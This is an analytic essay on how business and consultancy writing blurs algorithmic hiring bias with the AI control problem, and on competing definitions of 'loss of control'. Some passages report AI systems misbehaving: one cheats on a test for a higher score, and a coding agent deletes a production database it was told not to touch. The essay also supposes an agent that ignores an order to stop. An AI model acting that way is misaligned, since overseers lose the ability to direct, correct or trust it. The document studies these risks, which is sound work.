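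Within a day, BigDATAwire's *What AI Experts Fear from AI* (2021) had dropped the caveats. It opens with "Rogue AIs. Algorithmic bias. Job losses." and describes these as outcomes that AI developers fear from their own work, although the original finding was a forecast about customers. Deloitte had made this easier by writing loosely in its own commentary that respondents were "especially concerned" about bias.

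The report and the news story both list the two risks together, but readers of the news story would have concluded that experts worried about both in the same way.

### Product values at BCG

In 2024 the two topics gained a common heading, a word borrowed from researchers. *Bring Human Values to AI* (Abernethy, Candelon and colleagues, 2024) appeared in the March–April issue of *Harvard Business Review*, and the same five authors published a shorter version in *Fortune* on 8 March. Two of them worked for Boston Consulting Group (BCG), including François Candelon, who ran its think tank, the BCG Henderson Institute.

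The opening, which the BCG Henderson Institute reproduces, describes OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 was "more aligned" as perhaps the first time a company had marketed an AI product by its alignment with human values. It traces the idea to a 1960 article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, which it presents as the beginning of a discipline that builds the values of a tool's creators into the tool. Wiener's article was largely a warning about machines that act too fast for people to intervene, so it belongs to the history of the control problem at least as much as to the history of product ethics. The same page calls "value alignment" a "product differentiator" and includes fairness, safety, dignity and helpfulness among the values.

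The Fortune column by Candelon, Abernethy and colleagues (2024), *Your AI products' values and behaviors could make or break your business*, shows how bias and unexpected behaviour come under this heading. It advises companies to define their values, weigh the trade-offs between them, collect human feedback and prepare for surprises. It discusses bias under human feedback, where it recommends RLHF, among other methods, for keeping a product to its values. The advice on surprises concerns the more unexpected behaviour that AI systems can display as they become larger and more powerful. The example is a chess-playing robot that mistook a child's hand for a piece and grabbed it.

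This is a common heading on the three-degree scale, because a biased product and an unpredictable one have both failed to behave in line with the company's values. But the unpredictable product is still some way from loss of control. Candelon and colleagues compare it to a medicine whose side effects emerge only after doctors have begun to prescribe it, and which often has to be withdrawn. Withdrawing a product works only if the company still can, so it would not have stopped the paperclip maker.

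The column also presents OpenAI's 82% figure for GPT-4 as a sign of "improved values", though the figure measured only how well the model followed the company's content rules.

### The World Economic Forum's white paper

The World Economic Forum, best known for its annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, published *AI Value Alignment* in October 2024. The paper came from the Forum's council on the future of AI, and Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI and the council's co-chair, wrote the foreword. The paper defines value alignment as making sure that AI systems behave consistently with human values, ethical principles and social norms.

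The paper discusses fairness in more detail. For credit scoring, one of its recurring examples, it recommends diverse training data and a measure called the disparate impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's. If a lender approves 60 of every 100 applicants from one group and 42 of every 100 from another, the ratio is 42/60, or 0.7. Equal approval rates would give a ratio of 1. The paper points out that somebody still has to choose a suitable notion of fairness and decide how much bias is acceptable.

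Loss of control gets only a few sentences, but they are explicit. The World Economic Forum says people remain responsible for AI even when systems become "more intelligent than humans and control becomes an issue", so developers should build in fail-safes and clear procedures for human intervention. The two subjects appear together in a passage on "red lines", limits that no AI system may cross. One sentence gives discrimination and harmful decisions made without human oversight as examples of what a red line might forbid.

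This paper has the clearest common heading of the group. It names and defines the problem and explicitly places both subjects under it, but it never calls discrimination a loss of control.

The paper criticizes guidelines for responsible AI because they "blend" distinct types of values. It separates human values such as justice, privacy and agency from technical qualities such as robustness and transparency. Fairness to applicants and a doctor's power to make the final decision both fall under human values, so a writer could respect the World Economic Forum's distinction and still treat bias and loss of control as one subject.

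Explainers for general business readers, such as those from IBM and the digital agency WeAreBrain, are more likely than the big consultancies' publications to equate algorithmic bias with loss of control outright.

### "Three stories, one question"

In June 2026, the trade publication Insurance Business covered loss of control and hiring bias in adjacent sections of one article. *Could AI actually escape human control?* (Sellers, 2026) discusses three news stories from that week, each in its own section. The first section, "The control problem", covers Anthropic's statement that a slowdown in frontier AI development would probably be good, and its warning that AI systems might eventually improve themselves with little human help. The second, "The bias problem", covers a Stanford-led study of four million job applications that employers had screened with algorithms. The third covers research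 on whether machines might be conscious.

So far the risks are only listed together, and the accounts of them are quite different. For bias, Sellers cites data from the Stanford study, in which one in ten positions showed "adverse impact" against Black applicants, meaning that their selection rate was below four-fifths of the rate for the most selected group. He also reports that different employers shared 42 of the models, so an applicant who failed at one company was likely to fail at others.

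The section on control has no comparable evidence about insurers. Sellers says the control problem is "not theoretical" for them, then cites a survey in which nearly a quarter of people in the industry thought AI was not ready for widespread use, while 82% of insurers expected it to dominate the industry. He argues that "control failures" are most likely where there is a gap between adoption and governance. This is a different meaning of "control" from Anthropic's, because Anthropic was writing about AI that develops its own successors, and an insurer with weak governance has a problem with internal controls.

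The final section, "Three stories, one question", puts the stories under a common heading. The last of its three questions is who would be liable if a model did serious harm through discrimination, loss of human oversight or decisions that nobody could explain, and whether directors' liability insurance would pay. Grouping these harms is reasonable from an insurer's point of view, because different kinds of accident can lead to a claim on the same policy, but the harms are still different in kind.

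Sellers also uses the phrase "structurally identical", to compare bias in hiring with bias in insurance, where models, too, learn discriminatory patterns from past data. He is probably right about that, but a hasty reader might think he is equating bias with loss of control.

### Microsoft and the AI insider

The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer gave companies a more practical reason to write about control. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), from February, had already listed loss of control among the dangerous capabilities of the company's most advanced models. It defines this as a model's ability to undermine human control so that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. The neighbouring entries cover weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy and manipulation, but not bias.

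Microsoft deals with bias in a separate document, its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, which sets out the principles it adopted in 2018, beginning with fairness. These documents treat the two risks separately, though the name "responsible AI" has begun to cover both. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* describes tools for testing AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, and for monitoring them in real-world use. The trade site IT Brief UK reported that Microsoft now wanted continuous oversight throughout a product's life, whereas a single review before release had once seemed enough.

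On 14 September Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) linked the draft to growing concern in the industry. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reported that the 37-page draft was about keeping people in meaningful control of superintelligence and would guide development from 2027.

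Satya Nadella had recommended Christian's book, which treats unfair algorithms and advanced AI as parts of one project. Five years later, however, in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, an essay of 10 October, Nadella (2026) explicitly set aside "the hard problem of alignment" and asked how companies can contain the models they buy when nobody fully understands them. He compared the models to insiders, the security term for people who already have legitimate access to a company's systems. Insiders can do harm without malice, because anyone with enough access can make a mistake or fall under somebody else's influence.

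Nadella's remedies are familiar from corporate security. A company should give each model an identity, limit its privileges, log its activity and build boundaries around it. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, counted seven rules in all. Free Press Journal's *'Assume AI Models Are Compromised'* also mentions tamper-proof logs, independent audits and disclosure of failures.

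This advice is much closer to the control problem than anything in the earlier consultancy lists, because it starts from the possibility that a capable system will act against its owner's wishes. It fits the Anthropic incidents, where a properly configured boundary would have kept the models off the internet. But companies developed their insider controls for employees, who are rarely much cleverer than the people monitoring them, so the advice is weaker against the system Bostrom described, which could outwit the people who designed the boundary.

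By November, the advice had reached boards in simpler form. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) drew on Nadella's remarks to a bank audience in Sydney. Neely, who advises boards, argued that companies have long known how to handle talented staff, and do not let people sign for the company's money just because they are good at analysis. He wanted companies to list every AI agent on the register of who may act on their behalf.

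## How does a merged text lead the reader from runaway machines to hiring bias?

A merged text usually moves from runaway machines to hiring bias by using a single word broad enough to cover both. An explainer from the digital agency WeAreBrain uses "uncontrolled", and IBM's explainer uses "misaligned". Either word can describe a machine that turns the earth into paperclip factories or a program that marks down women's résumés, so a writer can pass from one to the other without arguing that they are the same kind of thing. The change is especially hard to notice with "control", because auditors and managers already use that word every day for matters that have nothing to do with superintelligence.

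### WeAreBrain's control problem

Grunitz (2023), in *The AI control problem*, makes the whole journey in one short article. Mario Grunitz is a co-founder of WeAreBrain, which published the piece on its website in July 2023. Written out as premises, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI may surpass human intelligence and develop abilities that people can neither predict nor control.
2. An AI system built to make paperclips would do harm without any malice, because AI does what its designers specified, which may differ from what they intended.
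3. "Uncontrolled" AI systems may therefore act on their own, or make decisions that conflict with human values.
4. Training data contains human biases, which have already led to discrimination. *(The subject changes from runaway machines to biased data.)*
5. A company without control of its AI is run by algorithms and risks accidents, fines and a damaged reputation, and Amazon is an example. *(The subject changes again, to a company's grip on its own business.)*
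6. Testing, transparency, ethical design and monitoring keep AI systems controllable.
7. Companies that adopt these measures help to solve the control problem.

The article stops discussing superintelligence between steps 2 and 3. Grunitz ends the paperclip passage by naming three possible causes of disaster: badly designed superintelligence, "uncontrolled AI systems" and human negligence. The next part, on the current state of the control problem, discusses only the uncontrolled systems. From then on, "uncontrolled" can describe any AI system, however simple, that does something unwelcome.

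Grunitz puts the sentence about biased training data between a warning about systems that could make decisions against human values and one about intelligent systems "left to their own devices". Of the three, only the sentence on bias describes something that has happened, so it ends up serving as evidence for both warnings, though Grunitz never states the connection. A sympathetic reader could supply one, since a discriminatory decision also conflicts with human values, and a model trained on old résumés also does what its makers specified rather than what they wanted. Brian Christian believed something close to this, but half of the people he tried it on disagreed, so the connection needs an argument that the article doesn't provide.

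In step 5, Grunitz writes that when AI is out of a company's hands, "the business is essentially being run by algorithms". The varied examples include a factory robot that endangers a co-worker, a driverless car that makes a dangerous decision, and a virtual influencer that spreads misleading messages on behalf of a brand. Under reputation damage, after a remark about AI systems biased by culture, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation, Grunitz mentions Amazon in brackets but doesn't name the system. If it was the recruiting tool, Grunitz leaves out that Amazon noticed the bias itself and shut the project down.

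The remedies in step 6 suit the hiring tool much better than the paperclip maker. Quality-assurance staff can test a hiring tool for what Grunitz calls "embedded biases" before anyone uses it, and can keep checking its results afterwards. Testing a machine of the kind Bostrom described would be harder, because it could block attempts to interfere with it and would presumably anticipate the tests. Grunitz returns to superintelligence only at the end, remarking that AI remains controllable "for now".

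This is the strongest of the three degrees of merger. Grunitz asks where the world stands now with the control problem and answers by pointing to discrimination, thereby treating a biased system as AI that is already out of control.

### IBM's four risks

Jonker and Gomstyn travel in the opposite direction in their explainer for IBM, from hiring to paperclips, and they are more careful on the way. Their argument has about as many steps:

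1. AI systems do not have human values of their own, and their main goal is to complete the task their programmers gave them.
2. Developers therefore have to build values in. Otherwise the systems become misaligned and cause harm, sometimes catastrophically.
3. A hiring tool trained on data from a male workforce might favour men, so it is misaligned.
4. A boat-racing program that circled a lagoon to collect points, and never won the race, was misaligned. *(The standard changes from a social value to the developers' intention.)*
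5. A recommendation engine that promotes political misinformation, because people click on it, is misaligned. *(The standard changes again, to the interests of users.)*
6. A superintelligence that turned the earth into paperclip factories would be misaligned. *(The subject changes from existing software to a hypothetical machine that nobody could stop.)*
7. Developers can align AI through human feedback, artificial training data, adversarial testing, company governance and ethics boards.

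Steps 3 to 6 are the explainer's four "risks of AI misalignment". What is the system misaligned with in each case?

| Example | What the system is out of line with |
| --- | --- |
| Hiring tool | Gender equality |
| Boat-racing program | What its developers wanted it to do |
| Recommendation engine | Users' well-being, and values such as truthfulness |
| Paperclip maker | Human values and goals in general |

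Of the four systems, only the boat-racing program clearly did something its developers didn't want. The company behind a recommendation engine may be happy with the clicks it gets, and an employer might not mind a hiring tool that prefers men. Jonker and Gomstyn can still call all four misaligned because they define alignment by "human values and goals", a phrase broad enough to cover what developers, users and everyone else want.

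The hiring tool also fits Jonker and Gomstyn's opening premise rather badly. They begin with a machine that causes harm because it has no human values and pursues only its task. That describes the paperclip maker well, but they attribute bias to human prejudices in the data or the algorithm, which means the hiring tool has picked up too much from people. They come close to noticing this later, when they cite Christian's worry that a machine may learn from what people have done and not from who they want to be. But they present this as a separate difficulty, under the heading of moral disagreement, and don't return to the hiring tool.

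To their credit, Jonker and Gomstyn introduce existential risk with "As far-fetched as it might sound", call the paperclip scenario hypothetical, and add that artificial general intelligence would have to exist first. They also report that OpenAI does not expect human feedback to be enough to align such a system, whereas Grunitz gives no such warning about testing and monitoring. Jonker and Gomstyn never call the hiring tool uncontrollable. Their explainer puts the two risks under a common heading, which is a weaker claim than Grunitz's.

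The order of the risks still makes biased hiring and extinction look like two ends of one scale, because the list moves by small steps from an everyday problem a personnel manager might face to the end of life on earth. An older copy of Jonker and Gomstyn's page has the same four risks with the same examples, so the February 2026 update did not change this part.

A reader also has to distinguish two similar terms. "Alignment" covers all four risks. "The alignment problem", a few paragraphs later, is the idea that AI becomes harder to predict and align as it grows more powerful, and Jonker and Gomstyn say that discussions of it often focus on superintelligence. Biased hiring is therefore a risk of misalignment, but it is unclear whether it is part of the alignment problem.

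Jonker also co-wrote IBM's other explainers, which sort the same risks differently. IBM's *What is AI safety?* lists bias, loss of control and existential risk as three separate types of risk, and says each needs different safety measures. It recommends more diverse data and fairness assessments for bias, while its entry on loss of control concerns autonomous agents that people may be unable to shut down. In *What is superalignment?*, Jonker and McGrath list bias next to loss of control among the dangers of superintelligent systems, because bias could be hard to find in a very complex system. This connection between the two subjects is specific and fairly plausible, and the alignment explainer lacks it.

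### Four meanings of "control"

A business reader meets the word "control" in at least four senses, often without any sign of which one the writer has in mind.

| Sense | Who controls what | Example of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal control | A company's procedures keep its operations within its rules | Somebody changes the settings of an AI tool without approval |
| Human review | A person checks a system's decisions and can overrule them | A doctor overlooks an error in a report written by AI |
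| Management | Executives direct the company's staff, brand and strategy | Employees use AI tools that the company doesn't know about |
| Control of a capable system | People can direct, correct or stop the system | The system prevents them from shutting it down |

The standard definition of internal control comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group sponsored by five associations of accountants, auditors and financial executives. COSO defines internal control as a process, carried out by a company's board, managers and staff, that gives "reasonable assurance", though never absolute assurance, that the company will meet its objectives in operations, reporting and compliance. Auditors expect controls to fail occasionally and want the company to find and repair the failures. That approach works for invoices, but it would be little comfort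 with a runaway machine, because a single failure could be beyond repair.

In this sense, bias is a matter of control. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) counts bias among the risks a company has to manage, because it can lead to lawsuits, penalties, a bad reputation and poor decisions. COSO wants companies to set limits on uses that may be unfair or illegal, and gives employment decisions as an example. If a system still produces biased outcomes, COSO treats them as a deficiency. Someone then has to work out how severe it is and what caused it, and report it to whoever can fix it.

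These controls are modest, as one of COSO's examples shows. An AI agent matches accounting records and may enter a match in the books without human approval only if its confidence exceeds a tested threshold and no company policy forbids it. A person handles everything else. Nobody can change the threshold alone, and after each change somebody checks a sample of the results. An auditor who finds that a company uses a hiring tool without any such checks can correctly report a control failure. That finding would be about the company's paperwork and supervision, and it would be just as correct if the tool were a spreadsheet.

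Control can also mean that a person reviews what a system does. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes human oversight as supervision by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence the system's operation or effects. The overseers in that study were tutors who read students' conversations with an AI system and gave feedback on its answers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report on one patient, from systemic oversight, in which someone watches many cases and redesigns or retrains the system if necessary.

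The distinction matters for bias because *Keeping an Eye on AI* says to check group fairness by monitoring many decisions over days or weeks. A recruiter who reviews one woman's rejection may find it reasonable, and a pattern of bias emerges only when somebody compares hundreds of applications. A company can therefore discriminate even if a person approves every decision.

Writers move easily from discussing human review to discussing the power to stop a machine. Grunitz writes that involving people in training and testing keeps algorithms "continuously controllable". IBM uses "human control" twice on its page about AI safety. Under loss of control, it is what people need to intervene or shut down a system that acts inappropriately. Under human oversight, it means having operators who monitor the system and make the final decision in critical situations. Such operators help with loss of control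 only if their decisions still affect the machine.

The management sense of control is the loosest. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* quotes a textbook that defines management control as the process by which managers make sure that the people they supervise carry out the intended strategy. Grunitz's company "run by algorithms" has lost this kind of control, and so has a company with a lot of "shadow AI", COSO's name for AI systems that staff use without the IT department's knowledge. PwC's *Accelerating innovation* (2017) asks how a business can "gain the control it needs to unleash the full potential of AI". Control here is what lets a board approve more AI, whereas someone worried about superintelligence would be alarmed by the word "unleash".

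The fourth sense is the one used in the control problem. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes at length, describes people losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes it names include deception, self-replication, resistance to having one's goals changed and "misalignment with human intent or values", but not discrimination. The Code says only that misalignment may lead to a loss of control, but a reader who has learned from IBM that a biased hiring tool is misaligned could conclude that the EU counts such a tool as a loss of control.

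The word "rogue" has spread in much the same way. PwC UK's *The responsible AI framework* recommends being able to find and correct "rogue" components of a software platform, or shut them down without taking the whole platform offline. Gomstyn and Jonker's *New ethics risks courtesy of AI agents?* applies "go rogue" to chatbots that leaked confidential information or sent offensive messages. NAVEX, a compliance vendor, is clearer about which meaning it intends. It sets aside the possibility that AI becomes self-aware and asks audit and risk teams to prepare controls and recovery plans for systems that go "haywire".

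### Where two meanings meet

The "Control" category in PwC's list of AI risks puts ordinary oversight beside rogue AI, using "control" in two senses. PwC first calls for oversight with clearly identified "risks and controls". Here "controls" are an auditor's procedures, a sense PwC certainly knows, since its *Fine tuning your internal controls with COSO* reproduces the COSO definition. Two lines later, without noting the change in meaning, PwC refers to the "inability to control malevolent AI", where "control" means overpowering something hostile.

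The Malaysian version of PwC's *AI you can trust* (2021) also includes the other two senses, since human agency concerns people's role in decisions and accountability is a matter for management. The six-heading scheme probably dates from about 2019, because PwC's *With AI's great power comes great responsibility* also uses it and cites a PwC guide from that year.

People outside the consultancies have the same difficulty. In *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) studied two Reddit forums in the first days after they became active. One was for users of OpenClaw, software for running AI agents, and the other was about Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and people mostly watch. People on both forums talked about human control, but OpenClaw users meant permissions, spending limits and ways of undoing an agent's mistakes, while those on the Moltbook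 forum were more concerned with whether to trust what an agent wrote and who was responsible for it.

The numbers behind this are rough because a statistical model sorted 698 discussion threads into three topics, and one analyst then matched each topic to a theme. Human control accounted for about 55% of the OpenClaw material and 20% of the Moltbook material. The same model put 79% of the Moltbook material under reliability, which is hard to reconcile with Shi and DiFranzo's description of a forum preoccupied with trust. Their practical warning is still sensible. Someone who treats the different kinds of control as interchangeable may apply a technical safeguard to a problem of trust, or put a disclosure label on a machine that needs a technical safeguard.

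### Specialists do not agree either

Researchers don't use "loss of control" precisely either. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* called it "poorly defined to date" and said that it covers a "very wide spectrum". The paper notes that, taken literally, the term includes even a chatbot getting around one of its own restrictions.

Even official definitions of loss of control differ. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defined it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". It also distinguished active loss of control, in which the systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which they don't. Brahm's worry at Bain about people getting used to remote bombing is closer to the passive kind.

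Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, compared the 2025 definition with the one in the EU Code and noted that the Code's wording arguably applies to things AI systems already do. One system cheats on a test to get a higher score, so its user cannot reliably direct it. A coding agent deleted a company's entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Neither incident meets the 2025 definition, because people had no trouble regaining control.

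Stix and colleagues also asked whether the 2025 definition included cases in which people could regain control, but only at enormous cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* settled this by including them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the new wording because it restricts the term to catastrophes, and bases its own classification on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". It adds that a permanent loss of control would not always mean extinction, because people might survive with no say in their own future.

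Apollo's answer to the disagreement is the scale of deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. To construct it, Stix and colleagues went through 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction. They then converted the damage into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

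Damage of $550 trillion, the top of the scale, scores 100. Deviation ends at $1.4 billion, which scores about 62. Stix and colleagues got this limit by adjusting for inflation the $1 billion that an American government assessment of national risks used for a cyberattack on data. Because the scale is logarithmic, the remaining 38 points cover damage up to nearly 400,000 times that limit.

The scale is meant to measure severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). But Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for both, so in practice they ranked the scenarios by cost. They admit that cost is an imperfect measure and that the boundaries are inexact. They want boundaries because, they argue, if the term "loss of control" stays vague, people may "cry wolf" over minor failures, and others may then dismiss the risk as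 speculation. This concern applies directly to merged texts.

Other industries did not offer a usable definition of "loss of control". In car safety, the phrase can mean a vehicle turning away from its driver's intended path. In cybersecurity, it can mean unauthorised access to personal data, and in the nuclear industry, either a runaway chain reaction or a missing piece of radioactive material. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses a different scale, with warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and few ways remain to contain the harm.

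*Reframing AI Loss of Control*, by Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, instead starts by defining control as the ability to set goals that one can plausibly attain, and then reliably achieve them. The goals must also require some effort, so wishing for the sunrise doesn't count as controlling it. On this view, what matters is whether people get what they want, and power over any particular machine is only a means to that, just as a large harvest won't feed a farmer who can't cook.

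To be in control, people must be able to set their goals and change them later. They also need a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and acting on it, and enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Finally, the parts of the system they rely on must have goals that fit their own.

This definition covers algorithmic bias. Chin and colleagues class unwanted discrimination as a misalignment of goals, citing AI that wrongly flagged benefits applicants in the Netherlands for fraud. They class biased facial recognition used by the police as a failure of sensing. People can lose control in these ways without any machine gaining it, and Chin and colleagues think this has been happening for a long time.

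The definition also covers a great deal else. Chin and colleagues' examples of misaligned goals include an Air Canada chatbot that offered discounts against company policy and the environmental damage from building AI. They also insist on asking who has lost control, and at what level, because one group may keep it while another loses it. Grunitz cannot adopt this definition after the fact, because *The AI control problem* is about people's control over AI systems. Chin and colleagues note that writers often blur losing control of an AI system with losing the ability to shape the world as one wants, implying that the first leads to the second without explaining how.

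## Is a biased hiring tool an instance of the control problem?

A biased hiring tool is usually not an instance of the control problem, which is about how people can keep the ability to change or switch off systems more capable than they are. The company that runs a hiring tool can normally do both. Under the broader definitions of alignment, a biased tool is still an alignment failure. Grunitz's explainer for WeAreBrain moves from bias to the control problem without arguing that they are connected. Researchers have a serious argument for connecting them, and it is better than anything in the business texts.

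### Two failures with one cause

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a legal scholar, called fairness and bias in machine learning "fundamentally alignment problems". As an example of the aim, they gave software that distinguishes job applicants by ability but not by gender or race. In the next sentence, they also classed the off-switch problem, how to build a machine that lets people shut it down, as an alignment problem.

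Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare giving a machine a goal to writing a contract. A contract to buy 100 pounds of peas for $200 next Tuesday might not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. No contract covers everything, so law and custom fill the gaps. A developer who gives a machine a goal also leaves gaps, but the machine has no customs to fill them with. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call an AI misaligned whenever it acts on a goal that differs from the true welfare of "relevant humans", by which they mean everyone its behaviour affects. For a hiring tool, that includes the applicants it rejects.

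Fairness researchers have their own version of this idea. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, point out that developers often care about something nobody can observe directly, such as how effective a teacher is, so they measure something else instead. COMPAS, the program that scores American defendants, treats a new arrest within two years as reoffending, although some people reoffend without being arrested. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms in the fairness literature come directly from such mismatches between what developers care about and what they measure. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives an employment example in which past salary stands in for an employee's quality. A woman whose last employer underpaid her would then look like a worse candidate.

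A well-known medical case shows this mechanism. According to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, American health systems used a commercial program to choose patients for extra care by predicting how much each would cost. Black patients have less access to treatment, so they cost less than equally ill white patients, and the program was less likely to pick them. Predicting medical need more directly made the scores fairer and more accurate.

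A similar question has been part of the law for decades. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, writes that under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the American agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination.

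Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a machine with an incomplete goal. People care about *L* features of the world, but the machine's goal includes only *J* of them, where *J* < *L*. Resources are limited, so more of one feature eventually means less of another. If the machine settles on a final state, every feature missing from its goal will have fallen to its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could still raise its score by reducing one of those features and using the freed resources to increase a feature in its goal.

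One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue (*a*), the quality of engagement (*b*), the diversity of content (*c*) and the well-being of the community (*d*), all equally:

*U* = *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, subject to *a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*² ≤ 100

The highest total the designers can get is 20, with 5 of each of the four features. Suppose the machine's goal includes only revenue and engagement, and no feature can fall below zero. The machine will end up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two. Its own score rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total the designers care about falls from 20 to 14.1.

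Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the damage has no limit if the neglected features can fall far enough and if pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Choosing a different incomplete set of features doesn't help. Even a small error in the goal may be enough, according to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025). In its main example, a machine receives a small reward for reaching a useful intermediate stage and a large one for reaching the real goal. The machine stays at the intermediate stage permanently because it keeps receiving the small reward there, whereas reaching the real goal would commit it to a long period with little reward.

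A hiring tool that has learned to prefer men and a machine that turns the earth into paperclip factories may both result from relying on an incomplete stand-in for what people want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make this connection themselves, citing Jacobs and Wallach's paper among work consistent with their results.

Opaque systems and weak oversight make both problems worse. Burrows warns that AI screeners can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. An employer who can't tell why a simple screener rejects women has little chance of noticing that a more capable system is hiding something. Bristow and colleagues list competitive pressure and limited accountability among the root causes that both research communities want to address.

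Some people who work on catastrophic risk accept the connection too. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes software that disproportionately rejects loan applications from minorities among its examples of misaligned models. The paper classes this software as a system without long-term goals, and considers misalignment in such systems easier to identify and address.

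### How far the argument goes

Two problems can share a cause and still be different. Faulty wiring can cause a fire or a power cut, but the two need different responses. The shared cause also isn't present in every case. Jacobs and Wallach attribute "many" harms to it, not all, and a face recognition system can do badly on dark-skinned women simply because its developers gave it too few pictures of them. People could also lose control of AI by gradually leaving more decisions to it, even if no system had a badly chosen goal.

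The theorem about unlimited damage also does not fit a hiring tool well. It applies to a machine that optimises indefinitely, whereas a résumé screener typically learns from old data and then ranks whoever applies. The screener's bias comes mostly from what it learned and much less from prolonged optimisation.

The most important limit is in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy, in which a person looks at the state of the world at regular intervals and either gives the machine a new goal or turns it off. They prove that things will keep improving for a while under fairly strict conditions. The machine must not waste resources or change the world faster than people can react, and its goal must always name the features that matter most at the moment. They add that the approach depends on the machine not hindering people who want to adjust its goal.

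The model therefore assumes that people control the system and shows how they can use that control to correct a bad goal. The control problem arises when people can no longer count on having that control.

### Two thousand applicants

An example helps to separate bias from loss of control. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a firm, and its hiring tool shortlists 200 of the men and 120 of the women. The women's selection rate of 12% is 0.60 times the men's rate of 20%, well below the American four-fifths guideline of 0.80.

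The firm's engineers then adjust the tool so that it shortlists 160 men and 160 women, which raises the ratio to 1.0. With the same 320 places, 177 men and 143 women would have been enough to meet the guideline. Forty more women get an interview. The firm could stop or correct the tool before the adjustment and still can afterwards, so its control over the tool has not changed.

Now suppose the firm uses an AI agent that also shortlists 160 men and 160 women. The firm fills its vacancies and orders the agent to stop, but the agent keeps inviting people to interviews. An auditor who checked only for bias would approve the agent because it treats men and women alike.

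Finally, an employer who prefers men might ask for a tool that favours them and get one that shortlists 200 men and 120 women. He could change it the same day, but he is satisfied with it.

| Case | Men | Women | Ratio | Can the operator stop or correct it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biased tool | 200 | 120 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Adjusted tool | 160 | 160 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Disobedient agent | 160 | 160 | 1.0 | No |
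| Tool of the employer who prefers men | 200 | 120 | 0.60 | Yes |

Two of these operators have a biased tool under their control, so biased hiring is not an instance of the control problem. A firm can also lose control of a system that treats both sexes equally, as in the case of the disobedient agent. A ratio of 1.0 doesn't prove that a system is fair in every respect, because it might have chosen the 160 women at random. But no other measure of fairness would reveal whether the agent obeys orders.

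The four-fifths figure comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, a standard for American employers since 1978. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The government's personnel office, OPM, then removed references to them from its hiring rules. National Law Review reported in July that the EEOC planned to rescind its own interpretive parts of the Guidelines in November, with effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* later reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. If the four-fifths guideline disappears, a ratio of 0.60 may become easier to defend, but the tool will be no easier or harder to switch off.

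### Objections to the example

The word "correct" causes some difficulty because Amazon's engineers could shut down their recruiting tool but could not be sure of removing its bias. The European Union's code defines control to include being able to modify a system reliably, so one could argue that Amazon had lost control. This is probably the best objection to the table. But the engineers were limited by what they knew. The tool did not hide information from them or undo their changes, and they could still shut it down, as they did.

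A firm that never compares its selection rates across groups has only nominal control, in the auditor's sense, and that is a good reason to compare them. But the firm could fix this with a spreadsheet, which wouldn't help much against a system that can outwit the people who supervise it.

When an employer who prefers men has control of his hiring tool, the problem is that society has too little control over the employer, and it already has courts and inspectors for that purpose. One could also say that society has lost control of the tool, but by that standard a burglar's crowbar is out of control too.

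Bias and loss of control could still occur together. If a hiring agent restored its old preference for men every time engineers retrained it, the bias would be a symptom of lost control, and an account that merged the two problems would describe it correctly. Such an agent would be much more unusual than the hiring tools in the lawsuits.

### Whose aims count

*Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) supplies two useful terms for the difference between the firm whose tool has an unwanted bias and the employer who ordered the bias. A system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, and social alignment if it pursues the goals of society as a whole, including everyone it affects.

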